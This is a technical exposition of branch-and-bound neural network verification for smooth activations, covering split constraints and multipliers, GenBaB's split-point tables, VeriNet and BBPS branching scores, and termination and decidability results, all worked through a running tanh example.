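With β = 0, the minimum over the box is -1.243, as before. With β = 0.396, the terms in s cancel, so the bound is -0.451 for every s. This is the best bound possible with these lines, and the verifier obtains it while still minimizing over the full box.

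For a first-layer neuron, z = w·x + b, there is an explicit formula for the bound as a function of β. Let the box have center m and half-widths ε_j, and let a·x + c be the bound without the multiplier. In the branch with z ≤ p, the bound becomes

D(β) = c + (a + βw)·m - Σ |a_j + βw_j| ε_j + β(b - p).

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-and-Verify* that the maximum of D over β ≥ 0 is the exact minimum of a·x + c over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. D is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints where some a_j + βw_j is zero, so the verifier can find the maximum by sorting the values -a_j/w_j and checking where the slope changes sign. This is equivalent to the greedy solution of a continuous knapsack problem and takes O(n log n) steps for n inputs. In the running example, every -a_j/w_j equals 0.396.

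Each split constraint has its own multiplier, and the verifier adjusts all the multipliers together by gradient ascent. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. Wang and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with fixed pre-activation intervals, the best choice of slopes and multipliers gives the same bound as a linear program with all the split constraints.

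The multiplier can also be understood as a tilt. Suppose σ(z) has a positive coefficient v in the output bound, so the verifier replaces it by its lower line L(z). Since

vL(z) + β(z - p) = v[L(z) + (β/v)(z - p)],

adding the multiplier term has the same effect as turning the line about the split point. The turned line is lower than L wherever z < p, so it is still a valid lower line on [l, p], although it may be steeper than any chord or tangent there. A method that can use any slope, such as the one by Kern and colleagues, can therefore reproduce the effect of the multiplier as long as v is not zero. A verifier that draws only chords and tangents cannot always do so.

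### Speed and empty subproblems

Measurements by Wang and colleagues on ReLU networks give a rough idea of how much the multiplier helps. On the deepest of three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, a branch-and-bound verifier based on linear programming took 2,751 seconds per property on average and reached the one-hour limit on 39% of properties. A verifier using CROWN without split constraints took 106 seconds and 2,455 branches. Beta-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing neurons as the linear-programming verifier, took 6.1 seconds and 205 branches.

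These comparisons are not fully controlled, because the two older verifiers' figures come from their own developers and bound propagation benefits from a graphics processor. The linear programs in that baseline also include the hidden neurons, unlike VeriNet's. But the number of branches does not depend on processor speed, and the twelvefold reduction from plain CROWN is consistent with the constraints making a large difference.

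Multipliers also let the verifier detect subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose it cuts 2s at 0 in the running example and later, in the half with 2s ≤ 0, cuts s at 0.5. No input satisfies both 2s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0.5. The two multiplier terms are 2β₁s and β₂(0.5 - s), and with β₂ = 2β₁ they add up to β₁. The verifier can make β₁ as large as it likes, so the bound soon exceeds any target and the verifier discards the branch, which plain propagation would keep splitting.

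### The running example with one cut

The least-area lines prove the left half once the verifier uses the constraint, but they fail on the right half, where 2s ≥ 0. There they give

h ≥ -0.109 - 0.668s,

whose minimum is -0.778 at s = 1, the same as before the split. A multiplier cannot help because s = 1 satisfies the constraint. The verifier has to choose better slopes.

In the right half, it keeps the chord 0.4820z as the lower line for tanh on [0, 2] and looks for an upper line with the same slope for the other neuron. The tangent to tanh at 0.907 has that slope, and its equation is 0.4820z + 0.2825. It is valid on the whole of [-1, 1], so the verifier does not need to narrow the interval of s. Substituting both lines gives

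h ≥ 0.9640s - 2(0.4820s + 0.2825) = -0.565.

In the left half, the least-area upper line for the second neuron, 0.8162z + 0.0546, is already a good choice. The matching lower line for tanh on [-2, 0] is the tangent at -0.458, which is 0.8162z - 0.0546. The terms in s cancel again, and

h ≥ -0.0546 - 2 × 0.0546 = -0.164.

Both bounds are above -0.58, so a single split proves the property. The multiplier is zero in both halves because neither bound depends on s, so neither can have its minimum at an excluded input.

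The split tightens the bound because the lower line for tanh(2s) has to hold over a shorter interval. Before the split, the line had to stay below the curve from z = -0.770 to z = 2. In the right half, it only has to do so from z = 0 to z = 2, so it can rise to the chord. At s = 0.907, this raises the lower bound on tanh(2s) from 0.856 to 0.874.

This calculation does not depend on the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, one neuron split is still enough, whereas a verifier that splits inputs would have to bisect 88 coordinates just to prove the box in which all of them are positive.

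### Intervals that stay as they were

A pre-activation split also restricts the inputs, so it could narrow many other neurons' intervals, but verifiers differ in how many of these they update.

GenBaB updates only the interval of the split neuron and keeps all the others from the initial bound propagation. VeriNet also recomputes the intervals in later layers, but not those in the split neuron's own layer or any earlier one. In the running example, both pre-activations are in the same layer, so neither method would tighten the interval of s, even though cutting 2s at 0 also confines s to half its range. If the verifier did use [-1, 0] for s in the left half, the best bound there would rise from -0.164 to -0.082, while the bound in the right half would stay at -0.565. The omission is harmless in this case because it affects only the left half, which the verifier has already proved.

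Splitting matters more when errors accumulate over several layers. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation v = 3 tanh(z), with z in [-1, 1]. Then v ranges over [-2.28, 2.28], and the least-area lines for tanh(v) leave an average gap of 0.48. If the verifier splits z at 0, v ranges over only [0, 2.28] in the right half, and new lines on that interval would leave an average gap of 0.33. A verifier that keeps the old interval for v misses this second improvement. Bisecting the input and propagating the new bounds through every layer would include it.

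Verifiers leave intervals alone because updating them takes a lot of computation. Each interval requires its own bound computation, and Zhou and colleagues point out that hidden neurons usually outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude. Wang and colleagues' formulation allows separate slopes and multipliers for every hidden neuron, which can give tighter bounds than a linear program with fixed intervals. But in a network with L layers of n neurons, the number of slopes alone is on the order of L²n², so Wang and colleagues share these variables within each layer to reduce the number to about L²n. Zhou and colleagues still consider this kind of optimization too computationally demanding to repeat throughout the search, and report that existing implementations optimize only the final bound.

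Clip-and-Verify stores the linear bounds that the initial propagation found for each neuron, then minimizes and maximizes them again over the inputs that satisfy the split constraint. It does not redraw any lines in earlier layers, so it is less thorough than a full propagation but much faster. In the running example, the formula for D(β) gives the exact range [-1, 0] for s in the left half.

The method also has a faster version that shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing all the remaining inputs and reuses that box for every neuron. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that updating the intervals this way can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating again. In the running example with two or more inputs, the faster version can't shrink the box, because even if the mean is at most 0, any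 single input can still be 1 if the others are low enough.

### The same neuron may need more cuts

For a narrow interval away from an inflection point, halving the interval quarters the relaxation gap, and cutting it into k equal pieces divides the gap by about k². Reducing the gap by a factor of 100 therefore takes about ten pieces, each of which is a separate subproblem.

The verifier may therefore split a neuron again if that neuron still contributes much of the error. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) accordingly describes activation splitting for tanh and sigmoid as a way to improve precision, not as a complete verification method.

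Repeatedly splitting one neuron's interval also has diminishing returns for the network as a whole. If that neuron accounts for 10% of the total error, removing its relaxation gap entirely leaves the other 90%, unless the split constraints or narrower intervals at other neurons reduce that too.

### A first-layer split is an oblique input cut

The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is z = w·x + b, so splitting its interval at z = p divides the input box along the hyperplane w·x = p - b. This cut is oblique and the two parts are not boxes, unless only one of the varying inputs has a nonzero weight.

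DCut gives each part its own rotated box, while GenBaB keeps the original box and represents the cut by a multiplier. GenBaB conveniently avoids the rotation, but its split updates only one interval, whereas DCut propagates through the whole network again.

A first-layer split is most useful when the network combines many inputs into a few important sums, such as the mean in the running example. One split halves the interval of such a sum, however many inputs it contains.

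For a deeper neuron, z is a nonlinear function of the inputs, so the surface z = p is usually curved, and no single hyperplane cut of the input space reproduces a curved split exactly. When the verifier carries the constraint back to the inputs, it can use only a linear approximation, as in the example with s - 0.3 and s + 0.3. It can still use the exact cut for the neuron's own relaxation, because the new interval ends at p.

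### Few inputs and many directions

The advantage reverses when a network has few inputs and many neurons that combine them differently. For example, a network might have two inputs in [-1, 1] and a first layer of 100 neurons with weights (cos θ, sin θ), with the angles θ spread evenly around the circle. Bisecting one input narrows the neurons' intervals by 25% on average. Bisecting both produces four boxes, and all 100 intervals are half as wide in each.

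A verifier could instead use the four subproblems to split two neurons once each. If every neuron contributes equally to the error and halving a neuron's interval cuts its contribution to a quarter, the two input bisections remove 75% of the first layer's error, while the two neuron splits remove 1.5%, not counting any benefit from the split constraints. The input bisections also narrow the intervals in later layers.

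Updating every interval after a neuron split would reduce this difference, but some neurons' intervals would stay the same. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron with pre-activation x + y and a split constraint x - y ≥ 0, which plain propagation ignores. With x and y in [-1, 1], x + y ranges over [-2, 2] both before and after the split, because the corners (-1, -1) and (1, 1) both satisfy the constraint. Bisecting x instead narrows the intervals of both x + y and x - y from width 4 to width 3.

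With a single input, the two kinds of split divide the inputs in the same way. A first-layer neuron has the pre-activation z = wx + b, and cutting it at p is the same as cutting x at (p - b)/w. The only difference is which intervals the verifier recomputes. If the running example has one input, then s = x, and there are three ways to make the same cut at x = 0:

| What the verifier cuts at 0 | Intervals it updates | Best bound for x ≤ 0 | Best bound for x ≥ 0 |
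|---|---|---|---|
| The input x | Both neurons | -0.082 | -0.565 |
| The pre-activation 2s | First neuron only | -0.164 | -0.565 |
| The pre-activation s | Second neuron only | -0.199 | -0.597 |

The last cut fails to prove the property. It leaves the interval of 2s at [-2, 2], so the lower line for tanh(2s) cannot rise, and the bound on the right side is the same as without a split. The constraint s ≥ 0 does not help because the relaxed problem attains its minimum at s = 0.770, which already satisfies it. Choosing the wrong neuron can therefore waste a cut even when the hyperplane is the right one. An input split avoids this problem here because it updates both neurons, but it requires more computation per subproblem in a large network.

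### From refining sigmoids to GenBaB

Dividing a smooth activation into pieces predates most neural network verifiers. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the sigmoid in a coarse approximation and refined it when it produced a spurious counterexample. A decade later, Henriksen and Lomuscio observed that existing refinement methods for sigmoid and tanh did not scale to large networks. They combined interval splits with linear programs and least-area lines in VeriNet, and applied it to networks with 3,000 hidden neurons.

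Methods from 2022 and 2023 brought neuron splitting for sigmoid and tanh closer to bound propagation and introduced new ways to choose which neuron to split. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues published at TACAS 2025, replaced VeriNet's linear programs with multipliers and extended splitting to GeLU, sine, multiplication and other operations. It is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN, which can therefore bisect inputs or split pre-activations.

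## Which neuron should be split, and at what point?

A verifier that splits ReLUs only has to choose the neuron, because 0 is the only sensible place to split. With sigmoid, tanh or GeLU, it also has to choose the split point p inside [l, u]. GenBaB computes good split points in advance, then compares neurons assuming each would be split at its precomputed point.

### Candidate rules for the split point

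The simplest rule is to cut at the midpoint (l + u)/2. *Closing the Loop*, which introduced the control-system verifier CLIPPER in September 2026, still uses this rule and leaves more sophisticated heuristics to future work.

VeriNet instead halves the range of the activation. For sigmoid and tanh, Henriksen and Lomuscio choose the p at which

σ(p) = (σ(l) + σ(u))/2.

This rule makes the curve rise by the same amount on each part. It would be a good rule if the relaxation consisted of two horizontal lines, because the gap on each part would then equal that rise. But real relaxations use slanted lines, which can follow a steep curve closely as long as it is fairly straight.

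Another candidate for the split point is the inflection point, which is 0 for sigmoid and tanh. After a split there, the curve bends in only one direction on each part, so the best bounding lines are the chord and the midpoint tangent.

GenBaB measures the quality of a cut directly. Shi and colleagues define a tightness loss, the area between the two lines summed over both parts:

loss(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (U₁(z) - L₁(z)) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (U₂(z) - L₂(z)) dz.

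Here L₁ and U₁ are the lines on [l, p], and L₂ and U₂ are the lines on [p, u]. All four depend on p. The best split point minimizes the loss. The gap between two straight lines varies linearly, so each integral equals the width of its interval times the gap at the midpoint, which makes the loss easy to compute by hand.

### Cutting tanh on [-3, 1]

For a tanh neuron on the interval [-3, 1], VeriNet's least-area lower line before any split is the tangent at the midpoint, -1, where its height is -0.762. The upper line is the tangent through the left endpoint, which touches the curve at about 0.970. The chord is not a valid upper line because its slope of 0.439 slightly exceeds the curve's slope of 0.420 at the right endpoint. The upper line's height at the midpoint is -0.117, so the gap there is 0.645, and multiplying by the interval's width of 4 gives a loss of 2.58.

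A cut at the midpoint, -1, gives these two parts:

- On [-3, -1] the chord and the tangent at -2 are 0.086 apart in the middle, which gives an area of 0.17.
- On [-1, 1] the lines are parallel and 0.109 apart, which gives an area of 0.22.

The loss falls to 0.39, less than a sixth of its original value.

Splitting at the inflection point, 0, gives a much worse result. The right part, [0, 1], has an area of only 0.08, but on [-3, 0] the chord and the tangent at -1.5 are 0.408 apart in the middle. That part has an area of 1.22, so the total loss is 1.30. VeriNet's rule splits nearby, at -0.117, and gives a loss of 1.14.

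The inflection point is a poor cut here because the curve is straightest there. One pair of lines can follow tanh fairly closely through 0, so the area on [-1, 1] is small. The curve is harder to follow further left, where it is nearly flat from -3 to -2 and then turns upward. A chord from -3 to 0 passes far above that bend. Cutting at -1 puts most of the flat tail in one part and the steep middle in the other, so each part is closer to a straight line.

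### When the midpoint is good enough

The midpoint does well on [-3, 1] partly by luck. It gives a loss of 0.390, and the lowest possible loss with these lines is 0.388, at about p = -1.04.

The midpoint should generally do well on narrow intervals, where the curvature is nearly constant. If the curvature has a constant size M over an interval of width w, the gap between the lines is Mw²/8, so the area between them is Mw³/8. Splitting the interval into parts of widths a and b reduces the total area to M(a³ + b³)/8, which is smallest when a = b, at a quarter of the original area.

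The side where the curve bends more sharply should get the narrower part. If the two parts have constant curvatures M₁ and M₂, the best widths a and b satisfy M₁a² = M₂b², so a part with four times the curvature should be half as wide.

Curvature can vary a lot over a wide interval, and the midpoint may then be a bad choice. The following table gives the loss for three wide intervals, with the split point in brackets:

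| Function and interval | No cut | Midpoint | VeriNet's rule | Inflection point | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh on [-3, 1] | 2.58 | 0.39 (-1) | 1.14 (-0.117) | 1.30 (0) | 0.39 (-1.04) |
| tanh on [0, 5] | 2.43 | 0.90 (2.5) | 1.09 (0.549) | none inside | 0.42 (1.4) |
| GeLU on [-1, 4] | 2.77 | 1.28 (1.5) | for S-shapes only | 1.21 (1.41) | 0.42 (0.2) |

On [0, 5] the midpoint lies on the flat part of tanh, so the left part still contains almost the whole bend. VeriNet's rule cuts too far to the left, before most of the bend. For GeLU on [-1, 4], the midpoint leaves three times as much loss as the best cut. GeLU is nearly straight above 3 and bends most sharply at 0, so the best cut is close to 0, where one would also cut a ReLU.

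In the running example, h = tanh(2s) - 2 tanh(s), the neuron with pre-activation 2s has the symmetric interval [-2, 2]. The midpoint, VeriNet's split point and the inflection point are all 0. Splitting there also gives the lowest loss, reducing it from 1.59 to 1.12.

### GenBaB's table of split points

Minimizing the loss at every split would slow the search, so GenBaB does it before verification begins. This is possible because the loss depends only on the activation function and on l and u. GenBaB goes through pairs of endpoints between -5 and 5, tries candidate split points in steps of 0.01, and stores the best one for each pair.

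During the search, GenBaB looks up the stored pair closest to the neuron's interval and uses that pair's split point. If that point isn't valid, GenBaB splits at the midpoint of the neuron's interval. This happens with an interval such as [6, 9], which lies entirely outside the table's range, so no stored point can fall inside it.

GenBaB builds the table once per model and reuses it for every property. Building it took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 55 for tanh and 82 for GeLU, so over 100 properties the GeLU table adds less than a second to each. A table for a function of one variable takes 4 MB. Multiplication has two inputs, each with its own interval, so its table takes 800 MB even with a coarser step of 0.1.

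If several nonlinear operations take the same value as input, as in an LSTM, GenBaB adds up their losses and chooses one split point for all of them. That point can be a compromise, since the best point for a tanh may be a poor one for a multiplication.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) instead refines the bounds on sigmoids in response to spurious counterexamples, as Pulina and Tacchella did in 2010. It therefore tightens the relaxation where it has just produced a spurious counterexample, whereas GenBaB's table does not depend on the property being verified.

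### A smaller area can give a worse bound

The tightness loss measures one neuron in isolation and weights every point of its interval and both lines equally. But the output bound may depend on only one of the lines, at only a few points, so a cut with a larger loss can give a better bound.

This happens in the running example if the verifier has to prove h > -0.56 instead of h > -0.58. The property still holds, since the true minimum is -0.5592. But cutting 2s at 0 gives best bounds of -0.164 and -0.565, and the second is now too low to prove it.

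Now cut 2s at 0.5 instead. The loss is higher, 1.16 compared with 1.12. But the lower line for tanh(2s) in the right part is now the chord over [0.5, 2], which follows the curve more closely near s = 1, where the minimum lies. Combining it with the tangent to tanh(s) at s = 1 gives

h ≥ -0.388 - 0.171s,

whose minimum over the box is -0.5592. The left part keeps its bound of -0.164, because the lines that gave it are still valid on the longer interval. The cut at 0.5 therefore proves the harder property, although the loss favors the cut at 0.

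Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared several neuron-by-neuron measures of tightness in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* and found that each was superior only on specific networks. An ideal split point would depend on the rest of the network and on the property being verified. GenBaB instead takes split points from a reusable table, which is less precise.

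### VeriNet's impact score

A network with four layers of 500 neurons has up to 2,000 neurons to split. Computing bounds for every candidate before each split would take thousands of passes, so verifiers estimate the benefit of each candidate with a score that takes less computation.

VeriNet computes its score from information that its bound propagation already produces. It propagates one linear equation per neuron, calculated as if every earlier neuron were on its lower line. It also keeps an error matrix E, where the entry E(k, j) is how much the equation for neuron k could change if neuron j were on its upper line instead.

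Each error starts as the largest gap between neuron j's two lines. VeriNet carries it forward to the output, multiplying it by the weights along the way and by the slopes of later neurons' lower lines. A neuron with a wide gap may therefore affect the output less than one with a narrow gap. To get a lower bound on an output, VeriNet adds all the negative errors to the equation, and to get an upper bound it adds all the positive ones.

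For a classifier, let c be the correct class and let T be the set of other classes that the verifier has not yet ruled out. The impact score of neuron j is

|T| · |min(E(c, j), 0)| + Σ max(E(t, j), 0), summed over t in T.

A neuron scores higher if it lowers the bound on the correct class or raises the bound on a rival class. VeriNet multiplies the first term by |T| because a higher bound on the correct class helps against every remaining rival. It then splits the neuron with the highest score.

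Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, an older verifier that finishes splitting one layer before it moves to the next. On fully connected ReLU networks, VeriNet was about ten times faster at proving most of the safe cases that needed splitting. They attribute much of the speedup to the choice of neuron, although the tools also differ in other ways.

The impact score also fails to account for how far a neuron's lower line lies below the curve. In the running example, tanh(2s) + 0.58 can be read as the score of the correct class and 2 tanh(s) as the score of the only other class. The neuron with pre-activation s has a gap of 0.109 and an output weight of 2, so its impact is 0.218. The neuron with pre-activation 2s has a larger gap, 0.398, but its impact is zero because VeriNet's equation already puts it on its lower line, and moving it to the upper line would only raise the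 correct class's score.

VeriNet would therefore split s. Whether that is a mistake depends on which lines the verifier uses afterward:

| Neuron cut at 0 | Bounds with least-area lines | Bounds with the best lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | -0.451 and -0.778 | -0.164 and -0.565 |
| s | -0.199 and -0.747 | -0.199 and -0.597 |

Splitting s gives a better bound in both halves than splitting 2s when the verifier uses least-area lines, as VeriNet does. With the best lines, splitting 2s is better in both halves, and only that split proves h > -0.58. A score that works well for one verifier may therefore rank neurons badly in another that optimizes its slopes.

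### What BaBSR leaves out

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* introduced BaBSR, a widely used score for ReLU neurons. The score estimates how much the output bound would rise if the verifier fixed a neuron's phase. Computing this accurately would require up to two backward passes per neuron, because fixing the phase changes the coefficients in every earlier layer. BaBSR ignores those changes and counts only the terms that change at the neuron itself.

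Let r = u/(u - l) be the slope of the ReLU's upper line, b the bias in its pre-activation, and -ν the coefficient of its output in the bound on h. The score is

|min(rνb, (r - 1)νb) - (ul/(u - l)) · max(ν, 0)|.

The first term estimates the change in the bias's contribution. The second is the contribution of the upper line's intercept (its height at z = 0), which disappears once the phase is fixed. One backward pass gives ν for every neuron, so the verifier can score them all at once. The paper's justification for the shortcut is that, in its test networks, these terms usually account for most of the improvement when a layer's weights have similar magnitudes.

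Shi and colleagues generalized BaBSR to compare scores on other activations. Their version replaces the chosen neuron's lines with those it would have after the split, then propagates the bound back to the previous layer's outputs. It stops there, keeping the constant and discarding the terms that multiply those outputs.

For smooth activations, the constant alone can be misleading. In a network with the single output h = tanh(z), where z = 2s lies in [-2, 2], the lower line before splitting is 0.582z - 0.199, which gives a lower bound on h of -1.362. After a split at z = 0, the lower lines are 0.420z - 0.342 on the left and 0.482z on the right. Minimizing them over the whole range of z gives -1.182 and -0.964, so the split improves the bound on both sides. But the constant on the left falls from -0.199 to -0.342, so the left half looks worse than the original problem if only the constants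 are compared.

A ReLU doesn't have this problem, because splitting at 0 always removes the intercept of its upper line. With tanh, a split can make the upper line flatter and lower at z = 0 but higher at the endpoint that determines the bound.

### BBPS follows the neuron back to the input

GenBaB's own score, Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS), keeps the linear term. It relies on the linear bounds z_l(x) ≤ z ≤ z_u(x), which GenBaB stores for every pre-activation during the initial propagation.

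To score a neuron, GenBaB takes its split point from the table and draws new lines for the two parts. For part k, where k is 1 or 2, propagating back to the neuron gives a bound of the form

h ≥ A_k z + c_k,

where c_k is a constant accumulated over all the neurons. Only the nonlinear operations directly after z get new lines, so GenBaB starts the propagation there and reuses stored results for the rest of the network.

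It then replaces z by the stored bound that matches the sign of A_k. The score for part k is

V_k = min over the box of [max(A_k, 0) · z_l(x) + min(A_k, 0) · z_u(x) + c_k].

In the tanh example above, this gives the correct values of -1.182 and -0.964. For a neuron deep in the network, the shortcut skips all the layers between that neuron and the input.

V_k is only an estimate, because the stored bounds come from the initial propagation and don't reflect later splits, and the formula has no multiplier for the new split constraint. GenBaB uses the estimate only to choose a neuron and then computes a proper bound for each subproblem, so a bad estimate can slow verification but cannot produce a false proof.

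### Measuring the score and the split point separately

Shi and colleagues tested both ideas on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with an input box that allows each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. For each network, they ran the verifier on 100 of the remaining images, with a time limit of 300 seconds per image.

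The baseline chooses neurons using the generalized BaBSR score and always splits them at the midpoint. The next version replaces BaBSR with BBPS, and full GenBaB also uses the table of optimized split points. Shi and colleagues report how many images each version verified. A network labeled 4×100 has four layers of 100 neurons.

| Activation | Network | BaBSR, midpoint | BBPS, midpoint | BBPS, optimized points |
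|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4×100 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4×500 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid | 6×100 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid | 6×200 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| tanh | 4×100 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| tanh | 6×100 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine | 4×100 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine | 4×200 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine | 4×500 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GeLU | 4×100 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU | 4×200 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GeLU | 4×500 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

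For sigmoid and tanh, nearly all the improvement comes from choosing better neurons. Across the six networks, BBPS raises the total number of verified images from 180 to 251, and optimizing the split points adds only four more. No network gains more than one image from the optimized points, and a difference that small could come from one run happening to finish just before the time limit.

The pattern is different on the GeLU networks, where BBPS adds 12 images in total and the optimized points add another 17. On the widest GeLU network, BBPS alone verified 36 images, fewer than the baseline's 39. Adding the optimized points only brought the count back to 39, so GenBaB's two improvements together gained nothing there. Shi and colleagues do not explain this result.

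The experiment does not combine BaBSR with optimized points, so it shows what the points add to BBPS but not what they would add to a less accurate score.

The shapes of the functions may explain why the split point matters more for GeLU, though the experiment does not test this. GeLU has one sharp bend around 0 and is nearly straight on both sides. If an interval extends much further on one side of 0 than on the other, its midpoint may miss the bend. On [-1, 4], for example, splitting at the best point leaves a third of the loss that splitting at the midpoint leaves. The sigmoid bends much more gently and its curvature varies slowly with z, so the midpoint should be close to optimal except on very wide intervals.

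Tanh fits this explanation less well. Its curvature is almost as strong as GeLU's, and on [0, 5] the best cut leaves less than half the loss that a midpoint cut leaves. Intervals like that may be rare in the tanh networks, or the neurons that have them may not affect the output much. Checking this would require the widths and positions of the intervals GenBaB splits, which Shi and colleagues do not report.

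### Trying the best candidates

BBPS has a much smaller advantage on ReLU networks. On a convolutional ReLU network, it verified 46.0% of 1,000 images, compared with 45.6% for BaBSR. Recent verifiers usually add a backup score to BaBSR, based on the intercept of the ReLU's upper line. With the backup score, both methods verified 46.2%. Shi and colleagues have no equivalent for smooth activations, because the intercept doesn't indicate how much a split tightens the relaxation of those functions.

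Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues developed for ReLU networks, chooses neurons more carefully. It uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, tentatively splits each one, and computes the actual bounds before choosing. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats FSB as a special case of a broader strategy that simulates splits before choosing one, but it also describes the search in terms of ReLU phases. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers still typically split piecewise linear neurons, although splitting has also worked for general activations.

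Computing real bounds for a shortlist may not lead to a better choice, because a poor filter may leave out the best neurons. Shi and colleagues tested a verifier that could split only ReLUs on a power-grid benchmark whose networks mix ReLUs with sigmoids, sines and products. The verifier proved 18 of the 22 provable properties with FSB and 21 with BBPS.

The two methods could also work together on smooth activations. BBPS would shortlist neurons and look up each one's split point in the table, and the verifier would then compute real bounds for the shortlist. The verifier could also try several split points for the same neuron, which would catch cases like the running example, where the cut with the smallest area does not give the best bound. Each trial requires extra bound computations, so the better splits would have to eliminate enough subproblems to save more computation than the trials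 use.

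## Does the search finish, and how does its size grow?

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that a property a verifier cannot prove on a whole input region may become provable on smaller pieces of it. For sigmoid, tanh and GeLU networks, a verifier that keeps bisecting every input eventually proves any property that holds with a positive margin.

Write the property as h > 0, so that the margin m is the minimum of h over the input box. The proof tracks how the error of linear bound propagation depends on w, the length of the box's longest edge:

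1. A first-layer neuron's pre-activation interval is at most w times the sum of its absolute weights, so its width is proportional to w.
2. The relaxation gap on an interval is at most a constant times the square of its width, so the first-layer gaps are proportional to w².
3. A deeper neuron's true range is also at most proportional to w, because the network's slopes are bounded. Its computed interval is wider than the true range only by the accumulated gaps, which are of order w². The interval is therefore still proportional to w, and its gap to w².
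4. Each gap reaches the output multiplied by weights and by slopes of later lines. Chords and tangents are never steeper than the activation itself, whose slope is at most 1/4 for sigmoid, 1 for tanh and 1.13 for GeLU, so these multipliers are bounded too.

The total error is therefore at most Cw² for some constant C that depends on the network. Any box with w < √(m/C) gets a positive bound, and repeated bisection shrinks every box to that size after finitely many cuts.

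In the running example, h = tanh(2s) - 2 tanh(s), where s is the mean of the inputs. The two neurons contribute errors of at most 2Mw² and Mw², with M = 0.770, so C = 2.31. The property h > -0.58 has a margin of 0.0208, so every box with edges shorter than 0.095 is certain to pass. Halving an edge of length 2 five times makes it short enough.

This derivation is original, but it resembles a published theorem. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) presents Charon, a verifier that splits inputs, and proves that a slightly modified version always terminates. The theorem assumes that the error shrinks in proportion to w, which is weaker than assuming w², and that every split reduces the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor. Halving the longest side satisfies the second assumption, because it multiplies the diameter by at most √(1 - 3/(4d)). The paper suggests that any cut away from the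 region's boundary is enough, but halving the short side of a long, thin box hardly changes its diameter.

Smart branching, which weights each edge by its coefficient in the linear bound, has no such guarantee. It may never cut a coordinate whose coefficient stays at zero, even if the relaxation error depends on that coordinate. A verifier can restore the guarantee by cutting the longest edge every so often.

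### When the margin is zero

A continuous function on a closed box reaches its minimum, so if h > 0 everywhere in the box, the minimum is positive and bisection will find a proof. If h is negative at some point, it is also negative in a neighborhood of that point, and a verifier that evaluates the network at the center of every box will eventually find a counterexample. In the remaining case, the minimum is exactly 0, so h > 0 is false but h ≥ 0 is true.

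Here the search can run forever. Take the same two neurons with different output weights and a single input s in [0, 1]:

h = tanh(s) - tanh(2s).

The minimum of h is about -0.30028, at s ≈ 0.5306. Suppose the verifier has to prove that h is never below its exact minimum. Tanh is concave for positive s, so a line below tanh(s) can touch the curve only at the ends of an interval. On any interval with the minimum point in its interior, the lower line is strictly below the curve at that point, so the computed bound is below the true minimum. The minimum is at an irrational s, so bisection never cuts there, and one interval always remains unproved.

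The search can still finish when the margin is zero. In the original running example, the minimum is at the endpoint s = 1, where both lines can meet their curves, so the bound is exact on a small enough interval and the search would finish.

Telling an exact zero from a very small number is also the obstacle in theory. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) covers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It proves that an algorithm that always decides verification questions for these networks exists if and only if one exists for all statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second algorithm exists, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the question as open.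 The theorem does not cover GeLU.

The answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture from number theory is, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no unexpected algebraic equations. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the conjecture implies this answer, and Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026). The conjecture remains unproved, although *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) notes that a weak version follows from a theorem of Ax.

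None of this affects a verifier that tolerates a small error. Charon's modified version stops as soon as it finds an input where the correct class leads by at most a chosen δ > 0, and it always ends with either a proof or such an input. *Verisig* (2018), which verifies physical systems with neural network controllers, shows that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if every constraint has a tolerance. For one hidden layer, it also proves decidability without a tolerance, under mild assumptions. Isac and colleagues point out that the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete, so solving it may be very slow.

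In practice, rounding also ends the search. VeriNet returns "underflow" if it runs out of floating-point precision before it reaches a verdict.

### What neuron splits need for the same guarantee

Pre-activation splitting can also prove every property with a positive margin if the verifier keeps refining every neuron whose error reaches the output and fully enforces the split constraints.

Suppose the verifier has cut every neuron's interval into pieces no wider than η. In each subproblem, a neuron's relaxed output then differs from the true activation by at most a constant multiple of η². If the relaxed values must also satisfy the split constraints, these differences add up to at most C′η² at the network's output, for another constant C′. The relaxed output is then at least m - C′η², which is positive once η is small enough. This argument is also original. The verifier can enforce the split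 constraints with a linear program that includes the hidden neurons, or with fully optimized multipliers.

The argument fails without the constraints, because the lines for a narrow piece may be far from the curve outside it. In the running example, ignoring the constraint 2s ≤ 0 lowered the least-area bound from -0.451 to -1.243. VeriNet's smaller linear program enforces constraints on deeper neurons only approximately, but the approximation improves as the verifier refines the earlier layers.

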